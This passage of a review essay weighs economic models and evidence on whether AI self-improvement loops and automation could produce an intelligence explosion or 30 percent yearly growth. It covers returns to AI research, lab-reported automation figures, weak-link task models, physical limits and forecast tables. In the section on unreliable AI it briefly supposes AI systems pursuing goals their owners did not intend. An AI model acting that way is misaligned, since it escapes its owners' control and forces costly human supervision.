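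They first estimate the size of the automated workforce. OpenAI has enough computing to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day. In one set of research tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would need no more computing to run than current ones.

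Better software also enlarges this workforce, because the same chips can run more or better AI researchers. If research effort grows in proportion to software quality, progress accelerates whenever $\lambda/\varphi$ is above one, even if chips and output don't grow. Estimates of the ratio for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, far above the 0.32 for the whole economy. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the economy-wide one includes spending on equipment as well as researchers.

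Chan and colleagues average the estimates to get $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\varphi = 1.01$, and assume that software quality at first doubles every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The other rows below apply the same formula to lower returns, with $\varphi$ and the first doubling time unchanged.

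| Returns to research | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.20 | 87% | 31 months |
| 1.07 | 95% | about 7 years |
| 1.00 | 100% | never |

The data are too uncertain to show which of these rows is right. For two of the three research areas, the 90 percent credible interval extends below one, where progress would fade. The estimates use the number of people publishing papers as a stand-in for research effort. They are probably biased upwards because they come from a period of rapid growth in compute, but they could also be biased downwards because they leave out most improvements made after a model's initial training.

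The time it takes to train models is another limit. When progress is ten times as fast, software quality has to double about every two weeks, yet training a leading model can take three months or more. Ord shows that if each round of improvement takes a fixed time, there can be no singularity, however large the improvements become. Growth could still be faster than exponential, with ever larger jumps at regular intervals. Companies might shorten the rounds by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but Chan and his co-authors say it's unclear how far that can go.

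### Are the loops strong enough yet?

Cunningham and his co-authors test whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration if human staff and compute stopped growing. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency, because both have roughly tripled each year. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15 percent.

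The actual gain appears to be smaller. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Anthropic staff estimated in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. If AI had no effect on their productivity at the start of that period, the gain is 9 percent per point. Reaching 15 percent would have required roughly a tenfold increase in productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising, so the average since early 2025 may understate the current gain.

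Their conclusion depends on how fast algorithms improve. They use an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that reaching the same capability takes a third as much compute. With another estimate they list, a tenfold improvement each year, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7 percent, which the 9 percent would exceed. With a slower estimate of 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to 18 percent. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If algorithmic progress hasn't sped up to match, the returns to research are lower and the threshold is higher.

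Even if the test is failed, AI progress can speed up for as long as AI companies keep adding staff and chips, which they are still doing.

### More researchers or better ones?

Many of these models treat a large enough number of weak researchers as equal to one excellent researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible. It would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

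His model, published in October 2026, therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. Progress accelerates by itself only if both improve fast enough. Efficiency gains alone leave the pace of research limited by the tasks that still need humans, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same compute over more tasks and gains no additional researchers.

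For efficiency, Tadepalli compares a 2.5-fold yearly improvement with research staff growing about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold of one. For capability, he uses data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on how long a task can be before models fail at it half the time. He combines this with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests to estimate that each doubling of this limit automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. After he removes the part of the trend due to extra compute, the returns are 3.45.

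Tadepalli then draws the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions hold in 49 percent of the draws. He warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. The more robust result is that efficiency is the tighter limit in 80 percent of draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. That rate also decides the result in Cunningham's test, so measuring it better would do more to settle the question than building another model.

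The capability estimate relies on the strong assumption that work inside AI companies resembles METR's 96 test tasks and that longer tasks are harder for AI. But deciding which experiment to run may take a researcher ten minutes and still be hard to automate. Tadepalli also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments. By one estimate, about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. If experiments must grow with the largest models, the limited data suggest that software alone couldn't produce an explosion.

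### What the laboratories report about themselves

Most of the evidence on how much AI research is automated comes from the companies doing that research. According to Chan and his co-authors, Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 percent early in 2026 to 26 percent in August. OpenAI and Google both report using AI in nearly all of their technical work.

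These figures are self-reported, and outsiders can't reproduce them. Anthropic derived its 26 percent by dividing its work into 378 categories, weighting them by staff time and rating how automated each one was. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic published only the totals, without the list of tasks or the individual ratings. Companies raising money have a reason to make their AI look productive, though they might also play down automation that could attract regulators.

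The measures also track different things. Code merged per engineer at Anthropic rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but more code doesn't mean proportionally more discoveries. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the fourfold estimate in Anthropic's survey. Both surveys relied on people's own impressions, and a 2025 METR experiment found that AI had reduced programmers' productivity, though it tested much older systems. AI's effect on productivity has clearly improved since then, but it's unclear by how much.

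Research quality is even harder to measure. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a project. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for 2025 models. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

### Faster AI progress and faster economic growth

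An intelligence explosion wouldn't necessarily bring explosive economic growth. The software loop needs AI that is good at improving AI, while explosive growth needs AI that is good at a wide range of other work. Cunningham and his co-authors call these narrow and broad capabilities, and think narrow ones are more likely to accelerate in the near term. AI can test thousands of changes to an algorithm and immediately measure which ones work. It can't learn as quickly in biology or construction, where feedback is slow and expensive. The result might be rapid advances in mathematics and software but slow progress in fields where ideas are harder to test.

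The economic loop can also operate inside a single company. If better AI brings in more revenue or investment, the company can buy more chips and improve its AI again, even if national output hardly changes. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, although most of the money these companies spend still comes from investors. AI progress could therefore accelerate for some time while world growth stayed near 3 percent.

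For the whole economy to accelerate, AI would have to raise $\beta$ above 0.68 by taking over ordinary work, or greatly raise the returns to research outside software. There is little sign of either so far. Cunningham and his co-authors cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

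## What could hold growth back?

One explanation for such small effects is that output still depends on work that AI doesn't do. If people keep doing some essential tasks, or if production needs something that investment can't increase, growth could level off far below 30 percent.

### How one slow task limits the rest

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton called for an end to the training of radiologists. There are more radiologists today than there were then, and they earn more. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains that radiologists do more than read scans, so automating part of the job can make the rest more valuable. The tasks are complements, and the ones left to people are weak links, meaning that they limit how much the whole job can produce.

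Erdil and Besiroglu model a whole economy in this way:

$$Y = A\left(\int_0^1 I_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}$$

$I_i$ is the amount of labour and machinery that goes into task $i$, and the integral adds up all the tasks. The number $\rho$ equals $(\sigma-1)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When $\sigma$ is below one, $\rho$ is negative and every task is essential. In an economy with two equally important tasks and an elasticity of one half, $\rho=-1$. Putting ten times as much input into one task then raises output by 82 percent, and even an infinite amount would only double output, because the input to the other task hasn't changed.

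Now suppose that AI makes all but a share $f$ of the tasks nearly free. Before automation, the economy does best by spreading its total input $I$ evenly, which gives output of $AI$. Afterwards, the automated tasks get so much input that they stop limiting anything. In the formula, a huge number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so these tasks drop out of the sum. People and machines that used to do them move to the remaining tasks, each of which now gets $I/f$. Output becomes

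$$Y = A\left(f\,(I/f)^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho} = A\,I\,f^{(1-\rho)/\rho}$$

so automation has multiplied it by $f^{(1-\rho)/\rho}$. With $\rho=-1$, this is simply $1/f^2$. If a tenth of tasks remain, output rises a hundredfold, and the economy could grow by 30 percent a year for more than 17 years on the way there. If 98 percent remain, output rises by 4 percent, once.

### Free software and the share left over

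Jones calculates that infinite software would make the United States only about 2 percent richer, because software is about 2 percent of GDP. This is half the 4 percent above, although both calculations use the same elasticity. Jones holds production outside software fixed, so output rises by a factor of $f^{1/\rho}$. Erdil and Besiroglu also let the freed programmers and their equipment move into other work, which multiplies output by a further $1/f$.

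The table gives output as a multiple of its starting level. Its elasticity of 0.3 is the value *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses for the American economy.

| Share of tasks left | Elasticity 0.5, nothing moves | Elasticity 0.5, freed inputs move | Elasticity 0.3, nothing moves | Elasticity 0.3, freed inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
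| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 5% | 20 | 400 | 3.6 | 72 |

Whether freed resources move to other tasks makes little difference when AI automates only software, but a large difference when it automates half the economy. In another of Jones's illustrations, reported in the Conversable Economist post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), AI replaces all cognitive labour, which accounts for half of all inputs, and output rises by 19 percent. The formula gives this figure for an elasticity of 0.2 if nothing moves. If all the freed labour moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise by 138 percent. Changing occupations takes time, so Jones's method suits the first few years after automation, and Erdil and Besiroglu's is the better guide over decades.

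The larger dispute is about the share left over. Moving down any column of the table changes the answer far more than switching between the two methods in the top row. People who agree on the formula will still expect growth of a few percent if they picture AI as very good software, and explosive growth if they picture it as a replacement for nearly all workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu may also disagree with Jones and Tonetti about the elasticity of substitution. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labour, and think only a value below about one third would block a very large increase in output. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They argue that estimates for capital and labour are too high for this purpose, because when machines get cheaper, firms both use more of them in automated tasks and automate further tasks. The estimates include both responses, so the elasticity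 between the tasks themselves must be lower. They also point to computers, whose share of American income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen. This is good evidence that the elasticity is below one, but it doesn't establish that it is 0.3 rather than 0.5. With a tenth of tasks still not automated, the increase in output would be 27-fold at 0.3 and 100-fold at 0.5.

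### What past automation contributed

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, treats AI as the latest stage of an automation process more than 200 years old. It also offers an explanation for why that process hasn't steadily raised growth or capital's share of income. Automation gives machines more tasks, which raises capital's share. But products made by improving machines get cheaper, so a growing part of spending goes to whatever is still slow and expensive to produce. This effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, pushes capital's share back down. The two forces can roughly cancel out, and growth can then stay low even when automation is nearly complete. Growth can still explode if AI entirely automates the production of both goods and ideas.

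Jones and Tonetti try to measure what has happened so far, using official data for American private business from 1950 to 2023 and for five industries over shorter periods. No agency records which tasks firms have automated, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. For private business, the automated share rises from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, which means machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

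Jones and Tonetti find that the switch to a machine adds nothing to productivity at first. A firm automates a task when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, and at that moment it saves no money. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving while people improve slowly. Their accounting equation for total factor productivity (TFP) is

$$\text{TFP growth} = \text{baseline} + s_K \times \text{gap}$$

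where $s_K$ is capital's share of income and the gap is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. The baseline covers people's own improvement and everything else. For private business since 1950, the baseline is −0.1 percent a year, capital's share is 0.35 and the gap is 3.6 percentage points, which gives the observed 1.2 percent. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87 percent of productivity growth would have disappeared.

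The estimate depends heavily on the automation rates that ChatGPT reported. If the true rate was half as high, the gap shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and automation explains almost nothing. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts automation's contribution at around half of past growth, compared with 87 percent in their March draft, which they label preliminary. The model also assumes a fixed list of tasks that all existed in 1950. New inventions can only provide better ways of doing those tasks, so the model leaves out kinds of work that nobody did before.

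### How slow would an explosion be?

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model in which research produces ideas that improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In their slower scenario, machines keep improving at the rate measured for private business as a whole. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than with constant 2 percent growth. Jones's slides from February and May show similar gains of 19 and 15 percent.

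In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth is almost the same for about 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or 3 percent of tasks are never automated. After that, growth explodes under full automation, but if some essential tasks can never be automated, it eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work.

The faster scenario assumes that every machine in the economy improves at the rate seen in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points instead of 3.6. In the March draft, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and reaches 9.6 percent in 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks must stay with people. The May slides, which call this scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere", raise growth in 2040 to 13 percent. The scenario starts at more than twice the growth rate the United States has had, so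 the economy isn't on this path yet.

How quickly growth speeds up depends on how fast machines take over the remaining human tasks. As long as capital's share of income is steady, the model's equations make growth per person roughly

$$0.5\% + \frac{x}{1-\sigma}$$

where $x$ is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over in a year. With an elasticity of 0.3, growth of 30 percent requires $x$ to be about 21 percent, twelve times the average since 1950. Growth of 13 percent requires about 9 percent. Anyone who expects explosive growth within Jones and Tonetti's framework has to believe in something like that twelvefold increase.

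Jones expects AI to change the world between 2015 and 2045 much more than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. His point is about how soon the change will come, and he gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the early public trials. In the essay on which the slides draw, Jones adds that weak links may bring harm sooner even as they delay the benefits, because an attacker who can use AI to hack the financial system needs to break only one link.

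### Is past automation a guide to AI?

Replying to an earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti, Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that nothing in their model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. Coey proposes several changes, three of which bear directly on how fast growth could be. In the model, new ideas improve machines in a fixed pattern across tasks, but companies would have strong reasons to aim research at the tasks slowing everything else down. The model also has a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI that speeds up progress in AI more than in other fields. And the parameters for how hard ideas are to find come from decades in which people did the research, whereas AI might change them by combining earlier work or choosing better experiments.

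The point about a single stock of ideas is the most damaging, because growth can accelerate in models that separate kinds of research even when it can't in a model that uses an economy-wide average. The point about aiming research at bottlenecks is weaker, because companies have always had reasons to work on bottlenecks, and the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year already includes the results. Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the equations as a separate kind of labour that investment can expand. But machines in the model can already replace people completely at a task once they are productive enough, so adding digital workers would change the result only if they could do tasks that otherwise still need people for decades in the model. He acknowledges that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them.

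The blog Bayesian Investor accepts most of the framework but predicts faster growth, at least 30 percent by 2040, against 13 percent in Jones's fastest case. It attributes nearly all the disagreement to when robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person. It predicts this will happen around 2030, and reads Jones's slower scenario as implying the 2040s or later. It argues that once none of the weak links is human labour, the elasticity between human and automated tasks no longer matters. It also objects that the industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can transfer what they learn from one task to another.

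The objection about the data is fair, but his date for robots is much less well supported. He bases it partly on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and claims that the pattern also holds for physical work. But METR's tasks are mostly done on a computer. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work likely to stay human for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. AI systems could become superhuman at software long before a robot could do either.

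The optimists' models also go beyond the evidence. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that predicting explosive growth means using economic models outside the conditions they have been tested in. Jones and Tonetti have based their model on more data, but the data describe machines that couldn't do most human work, so they are also extrapolating when they simulate machines that can.

### Energy, land and materials

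Even if machines did all the work, they would need power, space and raw materials. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the solar energy reaching the Earth is about a thousand times the energy people use. If energy use rose in step with output, the world economy could grow by 30 percent a year for 26 years before it ran out of sunlight. Land would run out sooner. About 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up, so built-up land could expand about 67-fold, enough for 16 years of such growth. Efficiency gains would lengthen both periods. People would presumably object to paving over the planet well before the land ran out, and their objections could slow growth.

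An input whose supply can't grow at all would limit growth more. The estimate that growth could reach 20 percent with land as the only fixed input assumed an elasticity of one. With an elasticity below one, the weak-link formula applies. Suppose land and natural resources earn 5 percent of income, can't expand and are as hard to replace as tasks are in the model. At an elasticity of 0.5, infinite amounts of everything else would then raise output only 20-fold, enough for about 11 years of 30 percent growth. At an elasticity of 0.3, the limit is 3.6-fold, or about five years. The true limit is looser, because mining companies can open new deposits and builders can use less material.

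Erdil and Besiroglu also try to estimate the chance of a bottleneck that nobody has identified. Since the agricultural era, growth has accelerated about 30-fold, and one important bottleneck has appeared, when population stopped growing with income. From this, a simple statistical rule for rare events gives a 40 percent chance that another will appear before growth accelerates tenfold. This forecast is based on one event, so it deserves little weight. Erdil and Besiroglu settle on a substantially lower probability, partly because enough cheap AI workers could bring a period of explosive growth before such a bottleneck took effect.

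### Time to build

Slow construction could limit growth even if there is room for a thousand times as much solar power. Erdil and Besiroglu find that construction delays would prevent explosive growth only if the world couldn't expand its stock of physical capital by about 30 percent a year. The nearest precedent is China's growth of around 10 percent a year, which reached about 15 percent in the best years. If the world could build no faster than that, its economy would grow by 10 to 15 percent a year.

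They think doubling China's best rate is feasible because AI could help with the building. That may be so, but the world as a whole can't borrow from richer countries as China did, and it would have to expand its chip factories, power stations and machine-tool makers at the same time. Of the physical limits, this one seems most likely to keep growth below the threshold during the first decade.

### Slow adoption and unreliable AI

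A large rise in output doesn't count as explosive growth if it is spread over a long time. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of a 10,000-fold rise in world output over 80 years, which would average 12 percent growth a year, about four times the present rate. To average 30 percent, the same rise would have to happen in about 35 years. They consider 30 to 40 years the slowest plausible transition, because estimates of the extra computing needed to get from economically noticeable AI to full automation don't exceed a factor of about ten billion. Even if machines took over the same number of tasks each year, growth would be slow at first and very fast near the end, when the last bottlenecks disappeared.

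Even capable AI may go unused, though, because setting up and training a system for a particular job has a fixed cost. Large firms can spread that cost over more output. *AI and Scale* (2026) includes this in a model of computer vision, the automated interpretation of images, and projects that 23 percent of American firms will have automated such work by 2035. Those firms employ 60 percent of workers, so adoption by a minority of firms can still affect most of the economy.

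Firms also have to check AI's work, accept liability for its mistakes and fit it into existing systems. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) assumes that AI could take over 60 percent of tasks and that these obstacles would limit actual use to 80 percent of that, leaving people just over half of all tasks. Nobody has measured these percentages, but we can use them to illustrate a partial transition. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would rise 3.7-fold if freed resources moved to the remaining tasks and 1.9-fold if they didn't. Over 20 years, that would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth in the first case and 3 in the second.

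Gradual improvement in AI needn't lead to gradual adoption. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb point out that automating one task changes the payoff from automating the others in the same job. A firm may therefore automate nothing for years and then automate several tasks together. If so, slow adoption up to now is weak evidence about future adoption.

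AI might also be capable but untrustworthy. If a system invents facts or pursues goals that its owners didn't intend, people have to supervise it, and the need for supervision limits output. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case in which people still do a quarter of tasks for this reason and the elasticity is one third. Output can then rise only eightfold, which over 20 years is 11 percent a year. They accept that this could well prevent explosive growth. They also warn against treating the objections as independent, because unreliable AI, slow adoption and legal limits would all hold growth back more if the elasticity is low and less if it is high.

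### Preference for human service

People may want a human teacher, nurse or footballer even if a machine could do the job. If they insist on human work for a tenth of the tasks they pay for, the calculation is the same as for any other weak link. Workers from the rest of the economy could move into these services, and output could rise 27-fold or 100-fold, depending on the elasticity, before the preference limited growth. Growth per person would then fall towards the rate at which people get better at serving one another, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

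Buyers would have to keep preferring human service despite a very large difference in price. As machines made everything else cheaper, an hour of human attention would become relatively more expensive, and some buyers would settle for the machine. Erdil and Besiroglu think people who raise this objection often underestimate how flexible AI would be if it could really substitute for people. The objection also applies mainly to consumer services, so it wouldn't rule out rapid growth in the output of data centres or weapons.

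### Laws as weak links

Lawmakers can create the same kind of bottleneck on purpose. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of rules that bar AI from courtrooms or hospitals without adequate human supervision. In the task model, such a rule keeps $f$ above zero however capable AI becomes. Erdil and Besiroglu distinguish these rules from limits on large training runs, which would delay AI's arrival in every kind of work, and from copyright rules that would deny developers training data.

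Rules on use would have to be very broad to keep growth low by themselves. If AI could otherwise do every task, lawmakers who wanted to limit growth to an average of 5 percent a year for 20 years would have to reserve about 61 percent of tasks for people at an elasticity of 0.5, or about half at 0.3. Reserving only 10 percent would let output rise at least 27-fold. Reserving the work of judges and surgeons for people might be wise for other reasons, but for a long time it would hardly slow the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu think it unlikely that regulation of any kind will prevent explosive growth, mainly because they doubt that strict rules would last.

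Because of weak links, a ban on automating a given share of tasks also forgoes more output as automation spreads. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, automating the first 1 percent of tasks raises output by 2 percent. When only a tenth of tasks remain human, automating another 1 percent of the original total raises output by 23 percent. A ban covering that last tenth would therefore block the automation that raises output most.

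## How large do economists and forecasters expect the gains to be?

Any estimate of the gains from AI depends on assumptions about how many tasks it will take over and how soon. These assumptions differ so much that published estimates for the United States range from less than 0.1 to more than 13 percentage points of extra growth a year.

Near the bottom of that range, Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, expects AI to add about 0.07 points a year to total factor productivity over a decade. Estimates from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for the US Congress, and from the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* are only slightly higher. At the top, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, describe a scenario in which AI adds more than 13 points to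 growth by the start of 2030. The paper, published in September by a research institute of the AI company Anthropic, also cites a 2023 estimate by Goldman Sachs economists and includes two milder scenarios. TIME reported an earlier estimate by Anthropic. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), surveys forecasts from economists and other groups and cites an OECD estimate.

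| Estimate | Period | What AI does | Points added per year | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | ten years | about 5% of tasks | 0.07 | total factor productivity |
| CBO | 2026 to 2036 | spreads gradually through firms | 0.1 | total factor productivity |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | to 2035 | some of the work that earns 40% of labour income | about 0.15 | output |
| OECD | ten years | spreads in the countries most exposed to it | 0.4 to 1.3 | output per worker |
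| Goldman Sachs | ten years | generative AI in wide use | about 1.5 | output per worker |
| Anthropic, earlier estimate | ten years | existing models in full use | 1.8 | output per worker |
| Economists asked by Karger and colleagues | 2045 to 2049 | can surpass people at most tasks by 2030 | 1.0 | output |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | year to January 2030 | 4% of tasks | 0.4 | output |
| The same, substantial | year to January 2030 | 12% of tasks | 3.4 | output |
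| The same, extreme | year to January 2030 | 30% of tasks | 13.4 | output |

The measures aren't quite interchangeable. A rise in total factor productivity raises output by a larger percentage, because firms invest more when returns are higher. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts Acemoglu's estimate of the output gain at 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years, or 0.11 to 0.16 percentage points a year. The economists' row shows how much their forecast rises if they assume rapid AI progress. It understates the total gain from AI because their ordinary forecast already includes some of it.

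### How Acemoglu arrives at 0.07

Acemoglu relies on Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by roughly those tasks' share of total costs, multiplied by the percentage saved on them. His calculation needs four numbers. AI could help with 19.9 percent of tasks, firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those within ten years, the average saving in labour costs is 27 percent, and labour makes up 57 percent of costs:

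$$0.199 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.57 \approx 0.007$$

That is 0.7 percent over the decade, or 0.07 percent a year. MIT's summary gives about 0.05 percent a year, which allows for tasks that are harder for AI to learn than those in the early experiments.

The saving of 27 percent fits the evidence on AI as an assistant. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most workplace experiments find productivity gains of 15 to 30 percent, and controlled studies usually find 20 to 60 percent. A system that does the whole job could save much more. But even if AI did its tasks at no cost, Acemoglu's formula would give a gain of only 2.6 percent over ten years, because AI would do so few tasks. Better AI can produce large gains in this calculation only if firms also use it for much more of their work.

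Acemoglu's figures for the share of tasks also look like his most dated inputs. The 19.9 percent comes from ratings researchers made in 2023, and the 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, where firms often had to build a separate system for each use. The Penn Wharton Budget Model follows his method but finds that 40 percent of labour income is exposed to generative AI, which by itself would double his result. If firms instead used AI for every task he counts as exposed, his result would rise more than fourfold, to 3.1 percent. If exposure were 40 percent, firms used AI for every exposed task, and AI cost nothing, it would reach 23 percent, or about 2 percentage points a year.

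*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) redoes the calculation and estimates a gain of about 20 percent over ten years. It keeps the 19.9 percent and the 57 percent, drops the profitability test, and replaces the cost saving with a projected productivity gain of 175 percent. Using the productivity gain as a cost saving is a mistake, or at least a very generous reading of the theorem, because nobody can save more than 100 percent of a cost. A 175 percent productivity gain means a worker gets 2.75 times as much done per hour, which cuts the labour cost of each task by 64 percent. With that saving, the overall gain is about 7 percent if firms use AI for every exposed task, and 1.7 percent if they use it for 23 percent of them.

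Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, so it is of little use for estimating the gains in an economy where AI does half the work. It also leaves out new products and faster research. Acemoglu's number is a reasonable estimate for a decade in which AI helps with one task in twenty, but it isn't evidence that AI will help with so few.

### What 15 percent growth would take

Korinek and his co-authors use a fuller model, in which tasks are hard to substitute for one another (an elasticity of 0.5) and workers need time to change occupations, but to a first approximation its productivity gain comes from Acemoglu's multiplication. The modest scenario uses nearly the same inputs as Acemoglu and gives the same 0.7 percent gain, but by 2030. The three scenarios differ mainly in how much work AI does and how much better it does that work. The Financial Express reported the outcomes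 in dollars at 2025 prices. The dollar figure in the first column comes from dividing those outcomes by the gains in the paper.

| In 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with AI | none | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | none | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that work AI does without a person | none | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| US output, trillions of dollars | about 33.5 | 34.1 | 36.3 | 44.4 |
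| Output compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the last year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The paper states that these scenarios are not predictions and attaches no probabilities to them. All three start from the same estimate that in mid-2026 AI was useful for about 14 percent of tasks and people used it for about a tenth of that work, or 1.4 percent of all tasks. To reach 30 percent by January 2030, AI's share of the country's work would have to double about every nine or ten months. It would have to double about every 14 months in the substantial scenario and about every 28 months in the modest one.

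Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, presented the extreme scenario at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in October. According to Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), which drew on Reuters, AI could increase American output by almost 50 percent by 2030. That increase is measured from today's output to 44 trillion dollars, so it includes growth that would have happened without AI, whose own contribution is 32 percent.

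Press accounts also exaggerate the scenario in other ways. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) and the Financial Express both report that growth of 15 percent would double the economy every four and a half years. Doubling at 15 percent a year takes just under five years; the shorter time comes from the paper's unrounded rate of 15.4 percent, a logarithmic change equal to an ordinary yearly increase of 16.6 percent. The model also stops in 2030, so 15 percent is the growth of a single year, and the paper does not show that it would last long enough for the economy to double. The Financial Express adds that AI would perform almost all knowledge-based tasks and repeatedly improve itself. In the paper, AI performs about half of today's cognitive work, and faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent because the model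 leaves out most of the feedback through which better AI speeds up AI research.

A more serious difficulty is finding the resources to build the machines. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Capital is normally 3.5 times annual output, according to the paper, so the extra capital would be worth about $66 trillion. That is roughly half of everything Americans would produce between mid-2026 and January 2030, and ordinary investment would take about another fifth. Unless foreigners paid for much of the extra capital, consumption would have to fall steeply even as the economy boomed.

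Korinek and his co-authors assume that capital responds strongly to a higher return, and don't model saving. They give as part of their reasoning that firms can build data centres in a year or two and raise the money anywhere in the world, but acknowledge that the response is larger than five years of saving at past rates would allow. With a much weaker response, the gain in output falls from 32 percent to 21 percent, and even that requires about $39 trillion of extra capital. The extreme scenario is therefore best read as the output possible with that much automation once the economy has built the equipment for it, which would probably take until well after 2030.

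The model also omits two things that could each push growth above 15 percent over a longer period. It has no robots, so people still do the physical work, and it can't produce the accelerating research loops that Korinek has modelled elsewhere.

Nearly all of the extra output in the extreme scenario goes to owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher than without AI. Total labour income is almost unchanged. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 percent lower than without AI, while wages in other occupations, where labour has become relatively scarce, are 34 percent higher.

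### What forecasters expect

Korinek and his co-authors work out what follows from their assumptions. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and his co-authors instead surveyed the beliefs of 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The organisers paid participants, who took eight hours on average to complete the survey. Few of the 4,866 experts invited took part, so those who did may not be typical. The results for economists are adjusted for experience and region, which changed them little.

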